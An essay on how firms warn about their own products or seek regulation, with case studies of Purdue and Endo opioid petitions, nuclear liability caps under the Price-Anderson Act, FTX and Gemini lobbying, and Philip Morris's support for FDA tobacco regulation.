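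On 16 April 2013, the day the patent expired, the FDA ruled that the original OxyContin had left the market for safety reasons and that it would accept no generic copies of it. The FDA's *Determination that the OXYCONTIN (Oxycodone Hydrochloride) Drug Products* (2013) relied mainly on laboratory and clinical tests. The new tablets were harder to crush and dissolve, and recreational users who snorted them finely crushed liked them less than the old ones. Studies of abuse outside the laboratory "suggest, but do not confirm" that people were snorting and injecting the drug less.

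The FDA treats an old drug as unsafe only if its benefits are too small to justify its risks, even when a newer drug is safer. In 2011 it told another company, ISTA Pharmaceuticals, that its older eye drops might still be "sufficiently safe" even if its new ones were safer. The FDA found that the original OxyContin's benefits no longer justified its risks, because it relieved pain no better than the new tablets and was easier to abuse.

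The ruling compared two kinds of tablet and did not discuss what people would take if they could no longer crush OxyContin. Many turned to heroin. In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (2018), the economists Alpert, Powell and Pacula compared American states and found that after the new tablets arrived, misuse of OxyContin fell most in the states where it had been most common, but heroin deaths also rose most there. They attributed a substantial share of the national rise in heroin deaths after 2010 to the new tablets. Purdue's warning about its old tablets was accurate, but replacing them did great harm, at least in the years that followed.

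Endo Pharmaceuticals made the same argument about Opana ER, another slow-release opioid. After replacing the original with a tablet designed to resist crushing, Endo petitioned the FDA in August 2012 to refuse generic copies of the old version. The FDA denied the petition on 10 May 2013, less than four weeks after ruling for Purdue. Gaffney (2013) reported in *In Shift, FDA Denies Endo Petition to Ban Generic Painkiller* that the agency found people could still cut, grind or chew the new tablets. It also called Endo's data on actual abuse "inconclusive", partly because the sample was small and the researchers might have overstated how much abuse there had been before the change.

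Weak data may not be the whole explanation. Gaffney points out that generic versions of the original Opana ER were already on sale, so a ruling for Endo would have meant removing them. The FDA also faced political pressure. Harold Rogers, who chaired the congressional committee that sets the FDA's budget, had threatened "consequences" if the agency allowed generic OxyContin. But he also wanted generic Opana ER kept off the market, and the FDA allowed it anyway, so pressure alone can't explain both decisions.

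Endo said after the ruling that tablets without protection against abuse would contribute to a significant increase in prescription drug abuse. Four years later the FDA asked it to withdraw the new version, which Endo had promoted as safer. Many people who had snorted the old tablets were injecting the new ones, and the FDA linked this to an outbreak of HIV and hepatitis C and to cases of a serious blood disorder. In July 2017 Endo agreed to stop selling the drug. The FDA had been right to doubt Endo's evidence in 2013, although it had let the new tablets stay on sale.

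### How often the FDA refuses

Two of these three companies failed to persuade the FDA, and most petitions against generics fail too. In *Citizen Petitions*, Carrier and Minniti (2016) studied all 124 petitions filed between 2011 and 2015 that asked the FDA to act against a pending generic application. Brand-name companies filed 92% of them. The FDA had ruled on 109 by the time of the study and had denied 100 of those (92%).

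Some of those denials were a matter of judgment. In 23 cases the FDA granted part of a petition and refused the rest, and Carrier and Minniti counted 17 of these as denials. In one, the FDA rejected every request that would have affected a competitor's testosterone gel and agreed only to consider label differences further. If all 23 counted as successes, the denial rate would fall to 76%. The FDA counts mixed rulings separately, and its figures since 2008 are 66% denied, 5% granted and 26% mixed. The FDA refuses most petitions by any of these counts, and the USC Schaeffer Center reports very high denial rates from 2001 through 2019.

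The timing of the petitions is more suspicious. Carrier and Minniti found that 39% of petitions arrived within six months of the end of a patent or other legal protection. The FDA denied 98% of these, according to Carrier's *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* (2018). A company with a sincere concern might be expected to raise it earlier, although it might have no reason to examine a generic until somebody applied to sell one.

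A petition can be worth filing even if it is almost certain to fail. Suppose one costs $500,000 to prepare and the drug earns $1 million a day while it has no generic competition. A 2% chance of delaying the generic by a month would be worth $600,000, more than the cost of the petition. Nobody knows how often such delays occur. The FDA reported only ten delayed approvals between 2008 and 2015, but it doesn't count a delay if it answers the petition within 150 days. Carrier objects that reviewing a petition can slow approval even within that time. He also acknowledges that the FDA may sometimes decide a petition early and wait to announce the decision until the generic is ready, in which case the petition causes no delay. The Suboxone decisions, both announced on the 150th day, are consistent with either explanation.

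Some petitions raise real hazards. In 2011 two companies asked the FDA to limit potentially DNA-damaging impurities in new oxycodone products, and the FDA agreed. RAPS, a society for people who work in drug regulation, reported that by 2013 the FDA had delayed generics at least seven times because it judged this necessary to protect public health.

The 92% figure includes many petitions that asked for more tests on a generic or questioned whether the body absorbs it as well as the brand. A company can ask for either without calling its own drug dangerous, so the figure is not a failure rate for own-product warnings. A company can also get what it wanted even when the FDA denies its petition. Purdue filed a petition against generic OxyContin in July 2012 and a second on the same subject in late August. It withdrew the first in October, and the FDA denied the second. Carrier and Minniti count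 that as a failure, but the FDA blocked generic copies of the original tablets in April 2013.

Petition counts also leave out the companies most likely to have shown restraint. A company that stopped selling a dangerous drug with ten years left on its patent, and had no replacement to promote, would have no reason to petition against generics. The FDA would have to decide why the company had stopped selling it only if somebody asked or applied to sell a copy, so the record might contain little more than a discontinuation notice. These files can therefore show in detail that Reckitt's warning came late and relied on weak data, but they can't show what share of drug makers warn for commercial reasons.

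### Thalidomide and the samples

A safety programme can keep competitors out even if the company never files a petition. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960. When the FDA approved Celgene's version in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, it required doctors, pharmacies and patients to register, and women who could become pregnant to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests. Celgene's warning was true, and the programme protected patients. Because the FDA required the programme, Celgene's compliance was not restraint as defined here.

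The programme also stopped ordinary wholesalers from selling thalidomide. A generic company needs samples of the brand-name drug to show that the body absorbs its copy in the same way. Carrier lists restricted distribution among the methods that brand companies have used to keep samples from competitors. The generic maker Mylan sued Celgene in 2014, alleging that Celgene had used safety as a pretext for refusing to sell it samples of thalidomide and a related cancer drug. Celgene said it had legitimate reasons, and the companies settled in 2019 before trial.

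The programme could still be necessary even if Mylan's allegation was true. The pregnancy tests protected patients whether or not Celgene sold samples to a laboratory, and a laboratory could take its own precautions. In December 2019, Congress gave generic companies the right to sue for samples and left the restrictions on patients in place. If a drug has restricted distribution, a company must first satisfy the FDA that it will handle the samples safely.

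## Hearings and laws: nuclear vendors and crypto exchanges

The drug makers asked a regulator to apply an existing law. In the 1950s General Electric (GE) and Westinghouse, the leading American reactor builders, warned about the reactors they were selling and asked Congress for a new law. More than sixty years later, the crypto exchanges FTX and Gemini also called for new rules, but they mostly warned about the rest of their industry.

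### What the reactor makers told Congress

Congress first let private companies own reactors in 1954. At that year's hearings, Francis McCune, who ran GE's atomic products division, said liability was a problem "bigger than any that business has ever had to face" (Mazuzan and Walker, *Controlling the Atom*, 1984). An accident could cost more than any contractor or insurance company was worth. McCune wanted companies to buy what insurance they could and the government to cover the rest, to protect "both industry and innocent people".

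GE continued its warnings in 1955, when its research director told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that a serious accident was extremely improbable but that its probability would never reach zero. The next year McCune called liability the "gravest problem" facing the business. Time reported that companies had committed more than $150 million to five atomic power plants but had not started building any. Westinghouse, by contrast, was willing to wait and see what insurers could offer when the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, asked companies for their views in 1955. But during the hearings on the eventual bill, its vice president Charles Weaver said the company could not risk its financial stability on a relatively small project, however important it was to the country.

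By May 1956 insurers had organised three pools that could together offer about $60 million of cover per site, four times the most they had offered any other industry. GE still wanted a law. In March 1957 McCune told the committee that without one GE would stop work on the Dresden plant, which it was building for a Chicago utility. All of GE's civilian nuclear contracts allowed it to stop work if it could not get liability protection.

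The threat may have been partly a bargaining position. After an earlier version of the bill stalled in 1956, AEC chairman Lewis Strauss told his colleagues that industry representatives had privately assured him the delay would not hold up their reactors. The New York utility Consolidated Edison said in 1955 that the lack of insurance would not stop its plans, and in 1956 that it would build its reactor but not fuel it without coverage. Testimony like this is good evidence of what a company wanted, because legislators could hold the company to it, but weaker evidence of motive, because witnesses choose the reasons they expect legislators to accept. GE could have given the same speech whether it feared bankruptcy or wanted cheap protection.

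In either case, GE was asking for money after an accident and for no limit on what it could sell. Chet Holifield, a California Democrat on the committee, wanted to build reactors at isolated government sites until people had more experience of running them. He joked that companies that had campaigned for private nuclear power were now "putting their big toe in the water" and asking for help. GE did support one safety measure that the AEC opposed. McCune wrote in favour of Senator Clinton Anderson's proposal for an expert committee to review every power reactor and publish its findings. But Anderson also sponsored the liability bill, so GE had a reason to please him.

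### The WASH-740 study

Anderson had asked the AEC how much damage a reactor accident could do. The AEC answered in March 1957 with a report known by its document number, WASH-740. Researchers led by Brookhaven National Laboratory considered a hypothetical reactor of 100 to 200 megawatts about thirty miles from a large city. If the containment building held, they expected no injuries to the public. In their worst case, half of the radioactive material produced by fission escaped into the air. This would kill up to 3,400 people, injure up to 43,000 and cause between $500,000 and $7 billion in property damage, depending mainly on the weather.

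The researchers could not calculate how likely such an accident was, so they asked experts. Many refused to guess. The few who answered put the chance of a major release between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year, numbers that the researchers said had "no demonstrable basis in fact". Using the most pessimistic figure, they assumed that 100 reactors were running and that each accident would kill 3,000 people. An accident would then happen once in 1,000 years on average, which works out to three deaths a year. Each American would have about one chance in 50 million of dying this way in any year, compared with about one in 5,000 of dying in a car accident. This low average risk did little to reassure insurers, because they would have to pay for all 3,000 deaths at once.

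The study was meant to help pass a law that the industry wanted, but opponents later used it against the industry. Time wrote that it had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any other argument. A 1965 update raised the worst case to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion of damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. The AEC did not publish that update at the time.

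### The Price-Anderson Act

President Eisenhower signed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957. It had three parts:

- The owner of a large reactor had to buy all the liability insurance that private companies would sell, then about $60 million.
- If an accident cost more, the government would pay up to another $500 million.
- Nobody owed the victims anything above the total of $560 million, although Congress could vote them more.

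The protection extended to the companies that designed, built and supplied the reactor. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed to indemnify Westinghouse for accidents from 25 November 1957. For two of Westinghouse's licences, it required only $250,000 of private insurance.

At a closed seminar in March 1956, manufacturers and utilities insisted on complete indemnity, and the AEC also proposed unlimited cover. Anderson wanted a ceiling because he doubted that Congress would approve an unlimited commitment. His staff director suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion. In June 1956 the AEC told the committee that a complete release from a plant of Dresden's size could do up to $900 million of property damage, but the committee kept its figure. In the worst case in WASH-740, $560 million would have paid victims eight cents for each dollar of damage. Both plans protected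 the vendors equally, so victims would bear any losses above the ceiling.

The act gave nuclear companies a regulatory advantage over sellers of coal plants, who had no such protection. It probably did not raise rivals' costs within the industry. Consolidated Edison's president had pointed out that a large company could carry the risk for a while but that smaller ones might be deterred, so the act may have helped small companies most. It is harder to say whether the act was a case of regulatory capture. Victims gained a guaranteed fund, whereas a bankrupt utility might not have been able to compensate them, and the companies made their case in public. But few legislators examined the bill, and Mazuzan and Walker write that the House struggled to keep enough members present for the debate.

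### Did the industry always minimise the risk?

Kayser-Bril (2026), in the AlgorithmWatch article *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI executives talk about future catastrophe to draw attention away from present harms. He writes that even the nuclear industry never tried this, and that it "always minimized the risk" of reactor catastrophes or, in some cases, their magnitude.

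The hearings contradict Kayser-Bril's word "always". McCune told Congress, in sessions that the press reported, that an accident might cost more than GE was worth. Nearly every witness who described a catastrophe also called it remote, and companies were more cheerful when they were not asking for protection. GE sponsored a cartoon for the public, *A Is for Atom* (1953), which shows atomic energy as giants, including a farmer, a healer and an engineer as well as a warrior. So the industry played down the probability of an accident but stressed its possible size when it needed Congress to insure it. Kayser-Bril's claim that AI companies use catastrophe differently is better supported, since the nuclear vendors were trying to settle who would pay for an accident and were not using the prospect of one to hide a present harm.

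### Sales and a confidential report

The warnings did not slow sales, and neither GE nor Westinghouse gave up business because of the hazard. In December 1963 GE agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price that made it look competitive with coal, and Westinghouse offered similar deals. Both companies wanted the business badly enough to sell below cost. They lost heavily on these contracts but created a market, and American utilities ordered about fifty reactors in 1966 and 1967, many of them several times as large as the one in WASH-740.

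GE was also less open about its own designs than about nuclear accidents in general. In 1975 a team under Charles Reed, a senior vice president, wrote an internal study of the company's boiling water reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, first heard of the study in a casual conversation with GE officials at San Francisco airport. In February 1976 three GE engineers, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, resigned over the safety of nuclear power. They implied in testimony to Congress that the Reed study described safety problems that GE had not disclosed. Reed answered that the study was meant to make the reactors run more reliably.

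Two NRC staff members read the report that month in GE's Washington office and found no new safety concerns. GE later gave the agency a list of 25 issues that had "some safety significance". The NRC voted in October 1980 to release the report. GE sued eight days later to stop it, and in 1986 the NRC decided to keep the report confidential. Extracts reached a newspaper anyway through a lawsuit between GE and the owners of an Ohio plant. The NRC then reviewed the report again in 1987 and concluded that it contained no safety issues its staff didn't already know about and gave no reason to restrict any GE reactor, though the staff and the industry were still studying some of the issues. The NRC also rejected a Californian environmental group's petition to have every GE reactor fixed or closed.

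The Reed report is a poor match for the tobacco companies' hidden research because the NRC had seen it within a year and thought it contained nothing new. But the NRC was partly judging its own past supervision, and the public could not check its conclusion. GE had publicly warned that some reactor might cause a catastrophe, but it went to court to keep a list of its own reactors' weaknesses private.

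### Renewals of the cap

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 gave the government ten years to offer cover to new reactors. Congress has extended that authority five times, most recently in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). In *Long-term Extension of Price-Anderson Needed to Advance Clean Energy Tech*, the Nuclear Energy Institute had welcomed a bill to extend it by 20 years, but Congress extended it by 40, to the end of 2065.

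In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with payments that every reactor owner must make after a serious accident anywhere in the country, which gives owners a reason to inspect one another's plants. The vendors contribute nothing. In testimony on a later renewal, the NRC put the total at $700 million, made up of $160 million of insurance for the site and up to $5 million from each of 108 reactors. By 2025 the site insurance was $500 million and each of 95 reactors could owe $165.9 million, for a total of about $16.3 billion, well above the 1957 limit even after inflation.

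Newer vendors have obtained better terms. A plant made of several small reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts counts as one reactor when calculating what it owes the common fund, as long as the whole plant is no larger than 1,300 megawatts. Six reactors of 120 megawatts would together owe $165.9 million instead of $995.6 million. Reactors below 100 megawatts owe nothing to the fund, and the government still pays for damage above their insurance, up to the original total of $560 million.

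The nuclear industry says, as it did in 1957, that it can't build without the Price-Anderson Act. The American Nuclear Society warns that failure to renew it would deter private companies. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (2021) records that Congress has let the authority lapse twice, from 1987 and from 2002. These lapses can't show whether vendors would have refused to build, because existing reactors kept their cover and American utilities were not ordering new ones.

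Some writers on AI want to copy the act. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) says it shows how a liability cap can encourage companies to adopt rigorous safety standards voluntarily. The statute is weak evidence for this, because the U.S. Congress made insurance and an indemnity agreement conditions of a reactor licence (Public Law 85-256, 1957). Owners had no choice about either, and the safety requirements also came from the licence.

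### What the cap is worth

A cap on damages is a subsidy if it lets companies avoid costs they would otherwise have to insure against or pay. The figures from 1957 show how hard it is to estimate the size of that subsidy. If an accident did $7 billion of damage, $6.44 billion of it would be above the limit. The unpaid damage would average $64,400 per reactor per year at the experts' most pessimistic odds, one in 100,000 a year, and $6.44 at their most optimistic, one in a billion.

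An estimate based on the insurers' prices is much larger. The insurers charged at least $1,000 a year for each million dollars of cover on a power reactor. At that rate, an insurer would break even if it lost the whole million once in 1,000 years, and at those odds the unpaid damage would average $6.44 million a year. But insurers also charge for uncertainty, and these insurers had promised to return much of the money after ten years if there were no large losses. The true chance of a catastrophe could therefore have been far lower.

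Later estimates have the same weakness. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell used insurance premiums to estimate the likely cost of larger accidents and valued the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year under the limit then in force. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office suggested in 2008 that the subsidy was worth less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new reactor.

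All these estimates use the price of insuring modest accidents to guess the cost of enormous ones, with which there is little experience. Payments for an American accident have never exceeded the site's insurance. The most expensive, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to payments of about $71 million. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion. But a utility could not pay $90 billion even without a cap, so the cap saves its owners less than the full amount of damage above it.

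Per-reactor estimates of the subsidy also leave out part of what the vendors gained. GE and Westinghouse wanted protection so that they could sell reactors at all. If McCune's threat was sincere, the act was worth as much to them as all their profits from the reactor business, however small the yearly subsidy to each plant.

### India's liability law

India offers a better test than the American lapses because it wanted to buy reactors. In 2010, with the Bhopal chemical disaster still in memory, its parliament passed a law that let a plant's operator recover compensation from a supplier whose faulty equipment had caused an accident. American vendors objected that most countries made only the operator liable. GE's chief executive, Jeffrey Immelt, said in 2015 that he would not put the company at risk for an Indian project. Westinghouse kept negotiating to build six reactors in Andhra Pradesh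 but signed no construction contract while the law was in force. Russia's state nuclear company continued to build at Kudankulam, but it had the Russian government's backing and an agreement that predated the law.

GE and Westinghouse lost business by staying out of India, so their fear of liability was probably real. But they were offering India the same reactors if somebody else accepted the risk, so they were not holding back because of the hazard itself. An Indian insurance pool for suppliers did not satisfy GE.

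In December 2025 India replaced its nuclear liability law. An operator can now recover money from a supplier only if a written contract between them allows it or if somebody caused the damage deliberately. This removes the obstacle vendors had complained about most, although price and land had also delayed the projects.

A 2007 act requires American nuclear suppliers to pay the United States' share of an international compensation fund for nuclear accidents. By early 2025 the Department of Energy was still working on the disputed formula for dividing the bill among them, and the industry was worried about the result.

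### FTX asks for supervision

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the crypto exchange FTX in 2019, testified to congressional committees three times between December 2021 and May 2022. He said that American crypto markets needed a federal supervisor to protect customers, and that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) should have more power over them. He warned about other crypto companies and gaps in the law, but presented FTX as a model for the industry that already managed its risks well.

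FTX also lobbied for a bill that two senators introduced in August 2022. It would have put the trading of bitcoin and similar assets under the CFTC and required exchanges to safeguard customers' property. On 19 October Bankman-Fried published his own proposed industry standards. They called for testing customers' knowledge before letting them trade risky products, and for a list of blocked addresses to stop criminals from moving money. He also suggested that companies might need a licence if their websites gave ordinary Americans access to decentralised finance, which is trading through software without a central exchange. Supporters of decentralised finance objected that this would hurt FTX's competitors, and Bankman-Fried said he would revise the draft.

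FTX filed for bankruptcy 23 days after its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, published his proposed standards for the crypto industry. In November 2023 a New York jury convicted him of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. Former colleagues had testified that FTX's software let his trading firm, Alameda Research, withdraw far more than it owned, which no other customer could do. Alameda spent FTX customers' money on investments, loan repayments and political donations. The judge found that customers had lost $8 billion and sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison. The bankruptcy managers later recovered enough to repay most customers what their accounts had been worth in dollars when FTX failed.

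Bankman-Fried was right that customers needed more protection, as his own exchange showed. Yet he supported a bill that would have prohibited conduct like his own. A company can easily support a strict rule if it does not expect to obey it, or if the rule would not affect most of its business. FTX's main exchange was based in the Bahamas, and the bill would mainly have affected its smaller American one.

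No one could have learned this from the testimony alone. The trial evidence came from software, account records and colleagues who had pleaded guilty. A few days after the bankruptcy, Bankman-Fried also told the journalist Kelsey Piper, in private messages that Vox published, that his support for regulation had been "just PR". The messages are imperfect evidence of what he had believed a year earlier, because he wrote them during the collapse, when he had reason to be bitter about regulators.

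### Gemini's rules for the revolution

In January 2019 Gemini, a crypto exchange founded by Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, ran advertisements in the New York subway with slogans such as "The Revolution Needs Rules". Gemini had held a New York trust company licence since 2015, so it already met some of the strictest rules in the country when it called for regulation. The advertisements implied that unregulated exchanges were dangerous and Gemini was safe. They fit the theory of raising rivals' costs, but an exchange that sincerely believed in regulation would also have got a licence first.

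Two years later Gemini launched Earn, which let customers lend their crypto to a company called Genesis for interest. Genesis stopped withdrawals in November 2022, after FTX failed, and about 340,000 customers could not withdraw roughly $900 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Gemini and Genesis for selling unregistered securities. Tyler Winklevoss called the case a "manufactured parking ticket". New York's attorney general made the more serious allegation that Gemini had told customers Earn was a low-risk investment while knowing that Genesis's loans were risky and, at one point, heavily concentrated in Alameda.

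Gemini settled with New York's financial regulator in February 2024, paying a $37 million fine and promising to ensure that customers got back at least $1.1 billion. Customers recovered their crypto in full that year. In June it settled with the state's attorney general, who banned it from running crypto lending programmes there. In January 2025 it paid $5 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to end a CFTC case. The CFTC alleged that Gemini had made misleading statements to it in 2017, when the company wanted approval for a bitcoin futures contract and had not yet bought its advertisements in praise of rules. The SEC dropped a separate case in January 2026, citing the customers' recovery.

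By then the twins were important political donors who had supported Donald Trump's 2024 campaign. In August 2025 they gave $21 million in bitcoin to a political committee that would back his crypto policies in the 2026 midterm elections. Congress had just passed a law on stablecoins, tokens meant to hold a steady value, one of which Gemini issues. The House had also passed a bill to move supervision of much crypto trading from the SEC to the CFTC, and a Senate committee advanced its own version in January 2026. Gemini was getting the clear rules it had asked for from a government much friendlier to the industry than the one in office when the SEC sued. An exchange would prefer clear rules it can easily follow, so its support for them does not show that it would welcome strict ones.

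Gemini also cared who would enforce the rules. In September 2025 Brian Quintenz, Trump's nominee to lead the CFTC, published private messages in which Tyler Winklevoss pressed him about Gemini's complaint that the agency's lawyers had treated it unfairly. Quintenz had declined to promise anything before his confirmation. He said he understood that the twins had then asked the president to pause his nomination. The White House later withdrew it. The messages include a request that was not in Gemini's subway ads, but they don't prove that the twins caused the withdrawal or that they were insincere in 2019.

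## Internal documents: Philip Morris and Meta

Quintenz chose which of Tyler Winklevoss's messages to publish. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over far more, including papers its managers never expected outsiders to read. In an American civil case, each side can demand the other's relevant emails, memos and presentations and question its executives under oath. Most of this material stays private unless a lawyer files it in court or a settlement requires its release.

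Tobacco companies have left the most complete record. In 1994 an anonymous sender mailed thousands of pages from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson to a medical professor in California. Four years later, settlements with American states required six leading tobacco companies to open their files, which held an estimated 40 million pages, according to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*.

Internal documents are usually better evidence of a company's motives than testimony to Congress, because colleagues planning a campaign have to tell each other what it is for. Employees may still flatter a superior or oversell a plan in these documents.

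### The cigarette label as a shield

The 1965 act that required cigarette packs to carry the words "may be hazardous to your health" also stopped states and federal agencies from requiring any other health statement on the packs. In 1969 Congress strengthened the warning and also barred states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising of properly labelled cigarettes.

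Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942. She and her husband sued three cigarette makers in 1983, the year before she died of lung cancer. The companies replied that the labelling acts protected them from liability for anything they had done after 1965. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted part of this defence. Seven of the nine justices agreed that the 1965 act stopped governments from writing their own labelling rules but left smokers free to sue for damages.

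The justices split over the 1969 act, and the view of four of them decided the outcome. They thought the act blocked claims that later advertising should have carried more or clearer warnings, and claims that advertising had undermined the warning on the pack. Smokers could still sue a company for breaking an express promise about safety, for committing fraud (by lying about its research, for example), or for conspiring to commit fraud.

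The label could also help a company persuade a jury that a smoker had accepted the risk. The Cipollone jury found Rose Cipollone 80% responsible for her illness because she had knowingly taken a risk, and it gave her estate nothing. It awarded her husband $400,000 because Liggett had broken promises about safety before 1966. An appeals court then ordered a new trial on several issues, and the family dropped the case in late 1992 without collecting any money.

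The companies continued to use the labelling acts as a defence for years. In *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good* (2008), smokers in Maine said that Philip Morris had deceived them by calling its cigarettes "light". Philip Morris and its parent company, Altria, argued that the labelling law blocked the suit. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four, so the law blocked many complaints about weak warnings but not claims that a company had lied.

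### Philip Morris asks for a regulator

Tobacco companies had a legal reason to deny that nicotine was addictive. A memo from their trade association, the Tobacco Institute, called addiction "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have", because a company could hardly defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* recounts that by October 1997 Philip Morris was ready to tell a Senate committee that smoking was addictive "under some definitions". In October 1999 the company acknowledged on a new website the overwhelming medical consensus that smoking causes lung cancer and other serious diseases. A year later it added that it agreed.

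Philip Morris was warning about its own product, but it did so 35 years after the Surgeon General, and in the same year it launched a publicity programme known internally as PM21. *Soda and Tobacco Industry Corporate Social Responsibility Campaigns* quotes the company's confidential description of the programme as an effort "to change the public's perception of Philip Morris".

In 1996 the FDA claimed authority over cigarettes, and Philip Morris and four competitors sued to stop it. The Supreme Court ruled for the companies in March 2000. But soon afterwards Philip Morris began campaigning for Congress to give the FDA authority over tobacco, saying that the industry would benefit from predictable rules.

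*Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (McDaniel and Malone, 2005) examines why the company supported FDA regulation, using about 3,000 of its released documents written after October 1998, mostly from 2000 and 2001. It concludes that Philip Morris mainly wanted to repair its reputation, which was hurting its share price, political influence and employees' morale. In March 2001 Steve Parrish, the senior vice president for corporate affairs, told the board that regulation was part of a plan to make the public see Philip Morris as a normal, legitimate corporation. A company poll that month found that 50% of adults viewed Philip Morris unfavourably, but only 35% did once they knew it supported FDA regulation.

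Before explaining its change of position, Philip Morris also ran 12 focus groups to learn which reasons people would believe. Participants found business reasons more plausible than moral ones, though the business reasons could still have been true. The company said both publicly and privately that some regulation was inevitable. Privately, it expected the Republican Congress of 2001 to pass a milder law than a Democratic one might pass later. This is close to what the theory of forestalling regulation predicts, except that Philip Morris hoped to avoid a strict law by getting a weaker one instead of by making voluntary promises.

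Philip Morris did not include one of its main demands in the policy paper it published in March 2001. It wanted any new law to keep the clause in the labelling acts that blocked some lawsuits. When its chief lobbyist, John Scruggs, learned that a senator's staff were drafting a repeal of the clause, he told them that the company would do everything in its power to kill the bill. He then reported to his colleagues that he had taken the chance to "fall on my sword".

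Philip Morris also hid its support for particular bills. In June 2001 Parrish told the *Washington Post* that the company had "significant problems" with a bill by Representative Tom Davis and did not back it. Yet its public relations firm seems to have prepared a packet to help Davis promote the bill, with talking points and a letter asking colleagues to sponsor it. A Philip Morris lawyer also told a congressman that opposition from other tobacco companies would stop people from seeing the effort as "pro-tobacco".

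McDaniel and Malone report little evidence that Philip Morris set out to raise its rivals' costs. But one of their three starting search terms was "societal alignment", the company's name for its plan to meet the public's expectations. That term would tend to turn up documents about the company's image, so the search could have missed documents about a plan to burden competitors.

There are also few files from the later years. In 2004 Philip Morris endorsed a much stricter bill that the main public health groups also supported. McDaniel and Malone thought it likely that the company knew the bill would fail, but they had only 115 Philip Morris documents from 2003 and none from 2004. Their guess looks weaker now because Altria also endorsed the bill that passed in 2009.

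### The law of 2009

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act gave the FDA authority over cigarettes in June 2009. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) called the law a compromise between tobacco control groups and Philip Morris. Philip Morris lost several of the points it had argued for in 2001.

| Issue | What Philip Morris wanted in 2001 | What the 2009 act did |
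|---|---|---|
| Warnings on packs | Text only, on 25% of the pack | Required large pictures on the front and back |
| "Light" and similar terms | Keep them | Banned them |
| Nicotine | No power for the FDA to eliminate it | Let the FDA reduce it, but not to zero |
| Products sold as less risky | Judge them by the benefit to individual smokers | Made the FDA weigh the effect on the whole population |
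| Lawsuits over warnings | Keep the clause that blocks some of them | Kept it, but let states restrict where and when cigarettes are advertised |

Under the act, any cigarette on sale by 15 February 2007 could stay on the market without FDA review. To sell a newer one, a company generally had to show the FDA that the cigarette was substantially equivalent to an older product or that selling it was appropriate for public health. Philip Morris sold about half of all American cigarettes, so it had the most to gain from rules that made it harder to launch new brands and run new advertising.

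Two of Philip Morris's main competitors, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the bill, and critics nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". That August the two companies and several smaller ones sued to overturn its marketing restrictions, but Philip Morris did not join them. Their opposition suggests that they expected to lose market share to Marlboro, though they would also have had reason to oppose a law that reduced everyone's sales.

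The FDA did not authorise a new cigarette under the act until June 2013, when it authorised two, both made by Lorillard. Marlboro's share of the American market was about 42% in both 2009 and 2023. This is what one would expect if the act had frozen the market, but smokers' loyalty to the brand might have kept its share steady anyway.

### Menthol and the other unused powers

Congress banned most cigarette flavours in the 2009 act but exempted menthol, which Glantz and colleagues say was in about 70% of the cigarettes smoked by African Americans. The best-selling menthol brand was Lorillard's Newport, so the exemption did not mainly protect Philip Morris. The FDA could still ban menthol, and proposed to do so in April 2022.

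The FDA sent its final rule banning menthol cigarettes to the White House in October 2023. The Biden administration never approved it, after what Christensen describes as intense lobbying (*Trump administration withdraws proposed menthol ban*). The Trump administration withdrew the proposal on 21 January 2025 (Gaulkin, Petrikovsky and Clissold, *Into the Ashtray*, 2025). A ban would probably have cost companies such as Altria and British American Tobacco, by then the owner of Newport, billions of dollars a year (Reuters, *Trump administration withdraws FDA plan to ban menthol cigarettes*, 2025). Health groups that had sued the FDA over its delays dropped their case that October (Tobacco Reporter, *Public Health Groups Drop Lawsuit Over FDA Menthol Ban Delay*).

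The FDA has been slow with its other powers too. A court struck down its first picture warnings in 2012, and lawsuits were still holding up the second set in early 2025. In January 2025, more than fifteen years after Congress let it reduce the nicotine in cigarettes, the agency proposed a limit that would make them much less addictive.

### Was the act a case of capture?

*Thank You for Regulating* (2014) argues in its subtitle that Philip Morris's embrace of regulation "helps the company but harms the agency". Glantz and colleagues go further, writing that even a perfect law would have helped Philip Morris because it would tend to preserve the status quo. But almost any law helps somebody, so a benefit to Philip Morris would not be enough to show regulatory capture.

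Their more specific objections are stronger. The FDA must consider whether a new standard is technically achievable and whether it would create demand for smuggled cigarettes, and a company can sue over either. Tobacco makers and growers also received three non-voting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee. Glantz and colleagues point to a precedent from 1968, when industry representatives joined a government working group on smoking. A federal judge found in 2006 that the industry had used its seats to keep track of the government's plans and to weaken research on cigarettes' health effects.

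The case for the act rests on how little authority governments had over cigarettes before it. No federal agency could order a company to change what was in a cigarette, and states could do little about cigarette advertising. The act's supporters also thought only a compromise bill could pass. About 21% of American adults smoked in 2009 and about 12% in 2022. The act can't account for all of that fall, because smoking had been declining since the 1960s.

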